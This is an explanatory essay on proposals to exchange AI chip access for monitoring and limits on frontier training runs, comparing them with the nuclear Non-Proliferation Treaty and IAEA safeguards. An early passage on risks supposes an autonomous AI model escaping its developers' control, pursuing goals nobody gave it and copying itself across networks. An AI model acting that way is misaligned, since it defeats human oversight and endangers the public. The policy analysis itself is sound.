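# Proposals to Trade AI Chip Access for Acceptance of Training-Run Safeguards

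## AI chips, training runs and export controls

Several authors have proposed that a state receive advanced AI chips in return for accepting monitoring of the largest AI training runs in its territory and limits on their size. They model this exchange on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear technology. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), one version of the proposal, takes its name from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech.

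### Training a model and using it

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models in data centres. Analysts usually count these chips in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10^15 operations a second. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its developers connect tens of thousands of chips with fast networking so that they all work on one problem.

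Training is the computation that produces a model from data. The model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which chips adjust repeatedly during training so that the model predicts the data better. Using the finished model, which engineers call inference, passes a new input through the weights without changing them. A single training run takes vastly more computing capacity, or compute, than a single use, but use takes more compute in total because a popular model answers millions of people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload. Yet one copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips to run.

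Proponents of the bargain want to prevent two sorts of harm. People might misuse a powerful model to attack computer systems or make weapons, especially biological ones. Or developers might lose control of a model that acts on its own, which could then pursue goals nobody gave it and perhaps copy itself across networks. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on use alone would not be enough to prevent the worst of these harms. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on hardware too modest for a regulator to notice, and a criminal group or a foreign state could steal the weights. A pathogen design can keep circulating long after the model has produced it. A model might even do damage inside the company that trained it, before release. The safeguards in these proposals (the monitoring, limits and safety rules that a state accepts) therefore apply mainly to training, which happens in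 far fewer places than use does.

### The size of a training run

The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. It follows from four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. They run below peak because they spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's model database, puts typical utilisation in large runs at 30 to 50 per cent. It gives the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 model whose training took about 2,500 chip-days on the V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second. Multiplying the chip-time in seconds by the peak speed and a utilisation of 0.3 gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP for the run.

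A training threshold is an amount of computation above which developers must report a training run, must seek approval for it or are barred from carrying it out. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required US developers to report any run above 10^26 FLOP. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 2.9 million chip-days. It would take 29 days on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, 96 days on 30,000 and more than two and a half years on 3,000. A country with few chips can therefore still carry out a large run, but the run takes longer, and AI develops so quickly that a run of several years is hardly worth starting.

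A cluster's power draw can be estimated from its number of chips. An H100 draws 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and by 1.08 to include cooling and other losses in the building, so the 30,000-chip cluster draws about 41 megawatts.

The size of a run can also be estimated from the model and its training data. For the common type of language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of pieces of text processed in training. Usually only the developer knows those figures for certain, whereas people outside the company can find evidence of its chips and power lines. An inspector with access to both the figures and the physical evidence could check one against the other. Outsiders' estimates have wide margins of error, and even those that Epoch AI labels "confident" allow for an error of a factor of three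 in either direction.

A FLOP count also measures computation rather than ability, and developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months, which would reduce it to an eighth after two years. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, no publicly known model had reached 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI dates the first to February 2025 and projected around 30 by the start of 2027. In December 2026, though, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used no more than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for any international agreement that relies on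 checking compute. A reply pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more. Even so, a fixed threshold will miss more and more of the capable models it was meant to catch.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) considers another possible basis for limits, which is how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. This measure leaves out everything the model learns in the later stage, when it is trained on tasks such as writing code.

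### Why governments reach for the chips

Data, algorithms and skilled people also matter to AI, but Sastry and colleagues argue that governments should start with the hardware because chips are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and very few firms make them.

Large data centres are easy to detect, because tens of thousands of chips need a large building with heavy cooling and enough power for a town. In 2023 there were only about 140 data centres of the class that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year. But a satellite image does not show what the machines inside are doing, most large data centres do ordinary computing, and a determined state could build underground.

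Access to AI chips can be restricted because chips are physical objects. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. But once an algorithm or a set of weights is public, anyone can copy it almost for free. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method. Chips are also easy to count, and their speed and memory can be measured, whereas there is no good unit for measuring research talent.

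The small number of producers may matter most for a bargain, since a state can trade access only to something that others cannot easily make. Nvidia, an American company, has more than 90 per cent of the market for the design of data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and O'Keefe names only Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States as major competitors. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes these machines, which took decades to develop. Japan, South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom hold important patents or supply equipment and materials. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the finished capacity. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per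 cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

According to O'Keefe, the United States and its allies together account for more than 90 per cent of the value of this chain. The United States alone is in a weaker position. CSIS (2025), another Washington think tank, concluded that American controls depend on the allies that hold the other chokepoints. For example, the Dutch government blocks exports of ASML's most advanced machines, which should in principle keep China from making chips of the two most advanced generations, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. China also has some leverage, because its share of the rare earths needed for semiconductors is about 90 per cent, according to Ruberry (2026) in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*.

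It is also not entirely clear what it means for a country to "hold" a step in the supply chain. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and distinguishes a firm's home country from where it produces. Swiss companies take part in nine elements, but only one of these is located in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four elements and has a domestic firm in one. Neither a headquarters nor a factory proves that the country's government could start or stop the supply.

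### What the United States has restricted

An export control is a national rule that forbids sending listed goods abroad or requires a licence to do so. Many listed goods are "dual-use", with both civilian and military applications. American controls on dual-use exports to China were light for a long time. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* counts $22.6 billion of dual-use exports on the control list in 2020, of which only 2.1 per cent needed a licence.

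That changed for chips on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and the equipment to manufacture them. The Bureau also announced limits on the help Americans could give to certain Chinese chip factories. Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) quotes the stated aim of restricting China's ability to buy or make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". The controls covered commercial buyers as well as the military. Some experts told Congress's researchers that Chinese policy blurs the line between the two, so a licensing officer may be unable to tell them apart. The Bureau tightened the rules in October 2023, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which AI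 chips need to run at full speed, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes. In January 2025 it capped chip exports to most of the world, a rule that the Trump administration soon withdrew. In December 2025 the administration opened the way for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100. The Congressional Research Service (2026) discusses this step and the legal question of licence fees.

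### Controls on actors and controls on activities

Rules on chips can serve two purposes that are easily confused. One is to deny a rival military and economic power. CNAS reasons this way when it recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, and denying China any compute that could give it a military or strategic advantage. The other is to prevent anyone, including allies and domestic companies, from building dangerous AI. The reporting duty in the 2023 executive order had this second purpose. It required American developers to notify the government of their largest training runs and hand over the results of safety tests.

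Suppose a company in an allied country wants chips to train a frontier model and has no plans to test it for dangerous capabilities, while a hospital in China wants a few of the same chips to read X-rays. Under a control on actors, the company gets its chips and the hospital does not. A control on activities does the opposite. The hospital's case is plausible because, as O'Keefe concedes, AI chips have a much wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium.

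The two kinds of control also need different information. To keep chips from a rival, an exporter has to know who the buyer is, who owns it and whether it will pass the chips on, and most of this checking happens before shipment. To prevent dangerous training, someone has to know what the chips are computing for as long as they are in use. This requires verification, in which other states check that a government is keeping its safeguards. O'Keefe wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew whether states could do this at an acceptable cost.

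A control on actors helps with prevention up to a point. A laboratory without chips cannot train a dangerous model, and O'Keefe would have member states use export controls for this purpose, so that outsiders cannot undercut the rules that members accept. But a control on actors leaves every approved buyer free to train as it likes, and it gives an excluded state no reason to make its AI development safer, because doing so would not get it any chips. A control on activities does even less for denial. A rival that kept every training run below the threshold could still use its chips to run finished models for its army, intelligence services and factories. An American official whose main worry is the Chinese military therefore has good reason to refuse a trade that an official worried about loss of control would accept.

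Actual rules often combine the two. The 2023 order also provided for reports on foreign customers who rented enough American computing power to train above the threshold, which tested both nationality and size. The latest American rule, in force since 19 November 2026, depends on who the customer is rather than what it computes, even though it covers chips that the customer uses remotely and never owns. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre falls under the rule's remote-access provision if it supplies significant compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

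## The nuclear bargain and its record

The nuclear bargain took fifteen years to assemble, and its first version did not require inspections. In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) told the UN General Assembly that the American monopoly on the bomb was over and that other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually learn how to build one. He proposed that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, give part of their uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) to a new international agency. The agency would guard this stock and distribute it for medicine, farming and especially electricity in regions that had little. Eisenhower saw it as a great virtue of the plan that governments could start before they agreed on a worldwide inspection system. He did not ask the countries receiving the material to promise anything in return.

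The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that its help served no military purpose. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) calls these two jobs the agency's dual mandate. The shared stock never became the large fuel bank that Eisenhower had described, and governments mostly sold or gave nuclear technology directly to one another. This trade could also help countries build nuclear weapons. A reactor that produces electricity also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. Most reactors also need enriched uranium, which contains a higher share of the easily split isotope than natural uranium does, and the centrifuges that enrich uranium for fuel can also enrich it for weapons.

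### What the parties promised

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968, a year later than Belfield dates it, and came into force in March 1970. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China qualified. Every other country could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

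In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and not to help any other state make them. In Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons. Both articles concern explosive devices, so a state that enriches uranium for a power station breaks neither, even if it learns most of what it would need for a bomb by doing so.

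Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept IAEA safeguards on all fissile material in its peaceful nuclear activities, so that inspectors can tell whether any of it has gone to weapons. The article's second paragraph bars all parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. Proposals for a chip bargain imitate this provision most closely because it makes inspection a condition of supply.

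In return, Article IV confirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge. States "in a position to do so" must also help others develop nuclear energy, with due regard for poorer regions. The article sets no quantities or timetable and creates no fund. Article V offers non-nuclear-weapon states the use of nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation, at a price that excludes research costs. Such explosions went out of favour, and the promised benefit turned out to be worthless.

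Article VI commits all parties to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, again with no deadline. The recipients therefore have precise duties that an agency checks, but nobody inspects whether the suppliers and the weapon states meet their looser ones. Article X allows any party to leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty has no clause on returning what a departing state has received.

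### How inspections grew

Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the first safeguards covered only research and experimental reactors, because many governments resisted anything wider. According to an IAEA history he quotes, states would then have regarded short-notice inspections as "inadmissible infractions of national sovereignty". During the 1960s the agency extended its rules to the other kinds of nuclear facility. In the early 1970s it finalized INFCIRC/153, the model for the comprehensive safeguards agreements that NPT members sign.

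Inspection under these agreements resembles a financial audit. The state declares its nuclear facilities and keeps accounts of the material in each one. Inspectors count and weigh containers, measure radiation, take samples and check that each facility matches its declared design. Cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has touched the material between visits. If the inspectors' measurements do not match the state's accounts, the agency asks for an explanation and can request wider access.

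The agency defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount needed for one weapon, which it puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It visits every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a bomb, and for the most sensitive material it aims for at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. Baker reports that critics think the quantities are too high by a factor of between two and eight and the intervals too long for modern centrifuges, but everyone involved is at least arguing about a fixed physical amount.

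An audit of declared material does not reveal a factory that the state never declared. In the early 1990s, Iraq came close to building a bomb using secret facilities while under a comprehensive agreement. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a second model agreement that the IAEA adopted in 1997. A state that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many such places at 24 hours' notice and, with some qualifications, take samples anywhere in the country to look for traces of uranium or plutonium.

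The Protocol is voluntary, and the agency still depends on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look. The agency is also slow to reach conclusions. For 2021, it reported that it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force had undeclared material or activity. But the system is cheap for what it does, with a verification budget of about $150 million for 2022.

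Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, and no state that acquired nuclear weapons while it was a party to the NPT. But he also cites a count of seven non-nuclear-weapon states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were parties: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Inspectors working under the older agreements missed the secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. After Israel bombed the Syrian site, they took several years to conclude that it had "very likely" been a reactor. Roberts is harsher in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*. Of the violations he lists, the agency itself detected only North Korea's, and he doubts that it could warn of a diversion quickly enough. He adds that its duty to promote nuclear power competes with its duty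 to police it.

Baker and Roberts disagree mostly about emphasis. Inspectors have done well where they had a declared site and something to count, and badly where they had neither. The Additional Protocol was meant to fix this, but it has hardly been tested. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while the Protocol was in operation, and it denies having done so. Inspectors did find unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites there.

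### Who enforces the condition

Inspectors can report violations but not punish them, and the NPT lists no penalties. Under the model agreement, the IAEA may suspend its own help and ask for the return of material and equipment, which is a weak threat against a government that has decided to build a bomb. Serious cases go to the UN Security Council, which decides how to respond. Most day-to-day enforcement therefore falls to the countries that sell nuclear technology.

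The main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India, which had never signed the NPT, exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. The group is an informal body that agrees common rules on what its members will sell and on what terms. At first, many suppliers required safeguards only on the item they sold, so a customer outside the treaty could run an inspected reactor next to an uninspected one. In 1992 the group made safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear activities a condition of major sales.

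Individual suppliers can ask for more. American law requires a cooperation agreement before major nuclear exports, and these agreements normally let the United States demand its material back if the customer explodes a nuclear device. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* describes a stricter version, known as the "Gold Standard", in which the customer promises not to make nuclear fuel. The United Arab Emirates made this promise in 2009 and Taiwan did so later, although Article IV allows them to make fuel. A senior State Department official soon said that she disliked the term because it cast doubt on every agreement that fell short of it. A supplier that demands more than its competitors do may also lose the sale.

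The suppliers' condition faced its hardest test in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at American urging, exempted India from the rule on full safeguards. India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and to open the civilian ones to the IAEA. In return it gained access to the world's civilian nuclear market while keeping its weapons and staying outside the NPT. Supporters could fairly say that inspectors would see more Indian reactors than before. But India had obtained the main benefit of the treaty without accepting its main duty, and states that had given up weapons for the same benefit noticed. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it, less because of safeguards than because Washington wanted India as a partner.

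That lapse was part of a pattern. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) examines why countries provide civilian nuclear help, using data on more than 2,000 bilateral agreements from 1950 to 2000. It finds strong support for a strategic explanation, in which suppliers help their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and very little evidence that they reward commitment to non-proliferation. Safeguards were a condition of the sale, but political alignment strongly influenced who received an offer. Distributing chips on the basis of safeguards alone would require something the nuclear suppliers did not manage.

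### Whether civilian help restrained weapons programmes

The bargain treats peaceful nuclear technology as a reward for restraint, but that technology could also help a country build weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) used the same kind of data to test whether countries that received civilian nuclear help later turned to weapons. Recipients were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they also faced a threat to their security. The link held even for help widely considered innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann added short histories of the Indian and Pakistani programmes and concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

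Cause and effect may be reversed. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training, and it will then appear in the data as a recipient that turned to weapons. Researchers can allow for the threats a country faces, but not easily for intentions it hides. Several replies to the article appeared together as Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. In his own research, Kroenig attributes the spread of weapons mainly to "sensitive" help, such as plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. If he is right, a supplier can sell reactors fairly safely as long as it keeps the fuel-making technology to itself.

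*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the IAEA's Technical Cooperation programme, the most widely available source of nuclear assistance, which earlier studies had left out. It found that countries whose projects concerned the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to have weapons programmes. This is awkward for the treaty, because the programme is one of the main ways members receive what Article IV promises them. The link appeared even though the help came through an international agency rather than a single government with its own motives, which fits Kroenig's view that the kind of help matters more than its source. However, states choose which projects to request, so the link could still reflect hidden intentions.

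Hymans (2011) disputes that civilian cooperation speeds up weapons programmes, arguing that it "may often subtly but seriously hamper" the ability of developing countries to build weapons. His case is Yugoslavia, which was one of the seven members that sought a bomb, and it never got one. A single country cannot overturn a pattern across thousands of agreements, but the case suggests that training a country's physicists abroad does not always bring it closer to a weapon.

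Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, best reconciles these results. He accepts that a nuclear energy programme increases a country's technical capacity, but argues that it also attracts outside attention, which makes a parallel weapons programme easier to discover, and leaves the country with more to lose from sanctions. He found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. Civilian nuclear assistance does raise capacity, as Fuhrmann says, but suppliers can offset this if the recipient still needs them and believes they would stop supplying it.

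This matters for chips because a chip buyer may depend on its supplier more than a reactor buyer does. A power reactor runs for decades, but Belfield points out that AI chips are hard to stockpile usefully because each generation is soon out of date, so a country that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying. The other half of Miller's condition is harder to meet, because India's exemption shows that even organised suppliers will not always refuse a customer they want good relations with.

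### The states that stayed outside

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they broke no promise under it by building nuclear weapons. Each believed that only a bomb would deter its enemies, and the treaty's offer of access to reactors was no substitute. Each also used foreign technology. Israel built its programme around a reactor that France had helped to construct before the treaty existed. Pakistan enriched uranium using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen from the Netherlands, and conditions on sales do not protect against theft.

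North Korea is more troubling for the bargain because it joined the treaty, in 1985. Inspectors making their first checks in the early 1990s found that the country had extracted more plutonium than it had declared, so the safeguards had worked. Years of diplomacy followed, including a 1994 deal under which North Korea would freeze its programme in return for fuel oil and new reactors. The deal collapsed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Other governments had more than a decade to act after the violation was detected, but they did not find a response that worked.

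The trade is not the only possible explanation for there being just four outsiders. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build nuclear weapons, but they also had an American promise to defend them. That promise is not part of the treaty, and for such countries it was probably worth more than help with reactors. Nobody has proposed an equivalent for AI, in which a state that forgoes frontier training could rely on a rival's frontier models for its defence.

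The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, in a 2015 article on collusion and the non-proliferation regime, give the superpowers an even larger role. They argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons because both stood to lose from it, although they were rivals in almost everything else. If they are right, superpower pressure did more to bring states into the treaty than the generous language of Article IV. The theory explains why Washington and Moscow drafted so much of the treaty together in the middle of the Cold War. It explains less well why Ireland, which had no bomb and no prospect of one, had campaigned for such a treaty since the late 1950s. Smaller states had their own reason to sign, since their neighbours would sign too. The collusion was also inconsistent. In the 1980s the United States kept aid flowing to Pakistan despite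 what it knew of the Pakistani nuclear programme, because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

The collusion account implies that a chip bargain's offer to third countries might matter much less than whether the United States and China both want to stop the same thing.

### Two classes of states

Many governments have always objected that the treaty made permanent the division between states that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not. Indian officials called it nuclear apartheid. Belfield cites Egeland (2017) for this complaint and expects critics to say the same of a ban on selling chips to states without approved safeguards. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent such limits.

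Article VI was meant to address the complaint, but the weapon states have not fulfilled it. They have cut their arsenals far below their Cold War peak, but all five still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after the treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The benefits promised to the other states have also disappointed some of them. O'Keefe writes that people in the Global South understandably feel that programmes such as the IAEA's have fallen short of their aspirations.

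A defender can reply that the inequality existed before the treaty and that the likely alternative was more nuclear-armed states, which would not have been much fairer to their neighbours. The members seem to have accepted some version of this argument, since they extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. But the resentment has had practical effects, because a state that feels cheated on disarmament (Article VI) can retaliate by resisting safeguards (Article III). Brazil's 2008 defence strategy, for example, ruled out new safeguards such as the Additional Protocol until the weapon states made progress on disarmament.

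A chip agreement could avoid part of this problem. NPT safeguards are compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons, whereas O'Keefe wants every member of Chips for Peace, including the United States, to regulate frontier development within its own borders. The rules would then formally apply to all members equally, but their effects would still be unequal if only two or three countries had enough chips to train a frontier model.

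### Are chips like uranium?

The case for copying the nuclear regime depends on a comparison between chips and nuclear material, which Belfield draws most fully. He likens training a frontier model to enriching uranium because both need an input that is rare, costly and hard to produce, and both take place in large facilities that outsiders can detect. He thinks AI is easier to control in one respect, because many steps in the production of AI chips have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, whereas each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59. A handful of countries could therefore control the supply by agreement.

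Belfield answers three objections that critics have raised to an "IAEA for AI." The first is that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree on the danger of AI. Belfield replies that the leading states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of each new model will supply the missing evidence. This only partly answers the objection. Baker notes that states negotiated nuclear inspections after clear demonstrations of what the weapons could do. A test that finds a model capable of helping with a pathogen is less dramatic evidence, and a government that wants to keep training can dispute it.

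The second objection is that AI is software, which nobody can physically lock away. Belfield accepts this for the finished model but not for the training run, which needs expensive equipment and a great deal of power. He estimates that a run in 2030 could use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts. His reply holds for the training run, but a thief can copy the resulting model file, so inspectors can't secure it by weighing and sealing it as they can with enriched uranium.

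Some critics also argue against building another IAEA because they think the first has failed. Belfield answers that most assessments credit it with remarkable success in setting standards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring compliance. Baker's evidence supports the narrower claim that the agency has been very good at monitoring declared material but became better at finding secret sites only after Iraq had embarrassed it. A new agency for AI would probably begin with the weaker kind of inspection the IAEA used before Iraq, and AI develops too fast for it to spend three decades improving.

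*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the comparison in more military terms. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Hendrycks and Wang have led an AI safety centre and an AI data company respectively. The paper urges governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium" by licensing each sale, recording where every chip is and sending inspectors to check that it is still there. It argues that compute largely determines what a model can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences the yield of a bomb, and cites a correlation of more than 95 per cent between training compute and performance on standard tests.

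They borrow the nuclear regime's export controls, though, and leave out its exchange of access for safeguards. They want to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, and they expect the great powers to restrain one another through the threat of sabotage. Someone could accept everything they write about chips and uranium and still see no reason to offer chips to a rival in return for safeguards.

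The compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, so any fixed number of FLOP goes out of date, even if compute and capability are highly correlated across many models. The IAEA, by contrast, can use the same significant quantity of plutonium for decades, because the amount in a bomb depends on physics and on a design that changes slowly. Belfield concedes that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, broke the link between frontier models and giant clusters. Nuclear inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth to collect the distinctive particles that enrichment scatters, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

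O'Keefe cautions that chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Access to chips is therefore a better thing to offer, because it is worth more to an ordinary economy than access to highly enriched uranium ever was. But withholding chips also does more harm to people who were never going to build anything dangerous, and inspectors would have far more innocent activity to sort through.

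Nuclear suppliers can sell a country reactors and low-enriched fuel while withholding the centrifuges. The Emirates, for example, bought reactors from South Korea after promising the United States not to make nuclear fuel. Chip suppliers cannot separate use from production in this way, because the chips that run a hospital's model can, in sufficient numbers, also train a new one. If training corresponds to enrichment, as Belfield suggests, the chips are closer to the centrifuges than to the uranium, and the finished model is closer to the fuel. Strictly copying the nuclear practice would mean letting other countries use models while keeping the chips at home. The proposals to trade chips for safeguards go further, because they would also export the means of training.

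## What the proposals would exchange

Suppose a country wants to buy 30,000 H100-equivalents for its hospitals, universities and software companies. The same chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months. Under a chips-for-safeguards bargain, the government would promise that nobody in its territory would train above an agreed limit, and it would let outsiders check. In return, the states that control the chip supply would license the shipment and keep licensing replacements as long as the government kept its promise. If inspectors found a forbidden run, those states would block the next shipment.

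The proposals offer conditional access, a supply of chips or computing capacity that continues only while the recipient keeps agreed safeguards. Five proposals published between 2023 and 2026 differ on who supplies the chips, what the recipient accepts and receives, who judges whether it has complied, and what it loses if it has not. The differences are large enough that a state could accept one proposal and refuse another.

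### Sale, embargo and political support

In a sale, the supplier wants money or investment. In August 2025 the US government let Nvidia sell its H20 chip and AMD its MI308 chip to China in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. The Brazilian government adviser Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, treats this as a sign, though a legally contested one, that Washington is willing to use commercial terms as a tool of governance. But the payment itself did not limit what the buyers could train. Allocating chips this way favours a rich but reckless government over a careful one with less money.

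Under an embargo, a buyer cannot gain access to chips by changing how it develops AI. After October 2022, for example, a Chinese developer could not have earned a licence for the best American chips by submitting its models to outside tests, because licensing depended on the buyer's country and ownership. If the supplier publishes terms for lifting the embargo and the target believes them, the embargo becomes a form of conditional access, with the ban as the penalty for not meeting the terms.

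Political aid is easier to mistake for conditional access, because the recipient does accept a condition. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a version of it in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", would secure the chip supply chain, develop AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and it would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace and hoped that even the adversaries would eventually decide it was better to accept than to keep competing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a much stricter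 treaty, counts the essay among plans to "race ahead while slowing opponents".

The comparison with Eisenhower is loose. He invited the Soviet Union to take part from the start, and the agency that grew out of his speech gave help on condition that it not be used for military purposes. Amodei's coalition would instead ask recipients to take its side, which has little to do with how safely a country trains its models. The coalition might give everything to a loyal country with no rules on training and nothing to a neutral one with strict rules. The offer also would not limit the coalition's own training, since the plan depends on the coalition staying ahead.

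Under the Validated End User programme, which began in 2007, the United States let approved organisations in China receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment, provided they accepted monitoring and kept to commitments about how they would use the goods. Gomes cites the programme as a precedent, and it shows that Washington has traded access for inspection before, even with Chinese customers. However, officials approved individual organisations rather than countries, and the commitments covered the end use of the goods, not the safety of anyone's AI.

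### Membership in return for regulation

Under O'Keefe's Chips for Peace proposal, all members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and working together to keep dangerous systems from non-member states.

Members would apply common standards to any frontier model developed or deployed in their territory, but only to prevent global catastrophes. Developers would test each model for specific dangerous capabilities before release. A model with none would be subject only to the member's ordinary law. If a model had such capabilities, the members' rules would determine whether and how the developer could release it, and O'Keefe expects that basic technical safeguards and normal law enforcement would often be enough. Governments would find the relevant developers by monitoring the largest providers and users of cloud computing. O'Keefe leaves the content of the standards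 open because nobody yet knows how to solve all the safety problems, so a state that joined early would be promising to follow rules that members had not yet negotiated.

O'Keefe calls the third commitment nonproliferation. Members would require developers to protect model weights from theft and might put mechanisms on exported chips to prevent certain risky uses. They would also coordinate their export controls and extend them beyond chips to large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. He thinks the arrangement could at first look much like COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western states agreed on what not to sell to the communist bloc.

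The commitments support one another. Benefit-sharing compensates states for the cost of regulation. A state that regulates also risks losing business to a country with laxer rules, or suffering from a catastrophe that begins there. Controls on chips reduce both risks by making it hard for outsiders to train a frontier model. O'Keefe says less about how regulation helps the other two commitments, but the link is easy to infer. Members can share a model more safely once they have tested it, and they can more easily justify withholding chips from others if they follow the same rules themselves.

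O'Keefe's proposal would let recipients choose among subsidised use of finished models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved capacity for running them, support for building domestic expertise, and cash. Despite the proposal's name, chips are not on the list, though reserved capacity comes closest to a supply of them. Chips matter mainly as something to lose, since a member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

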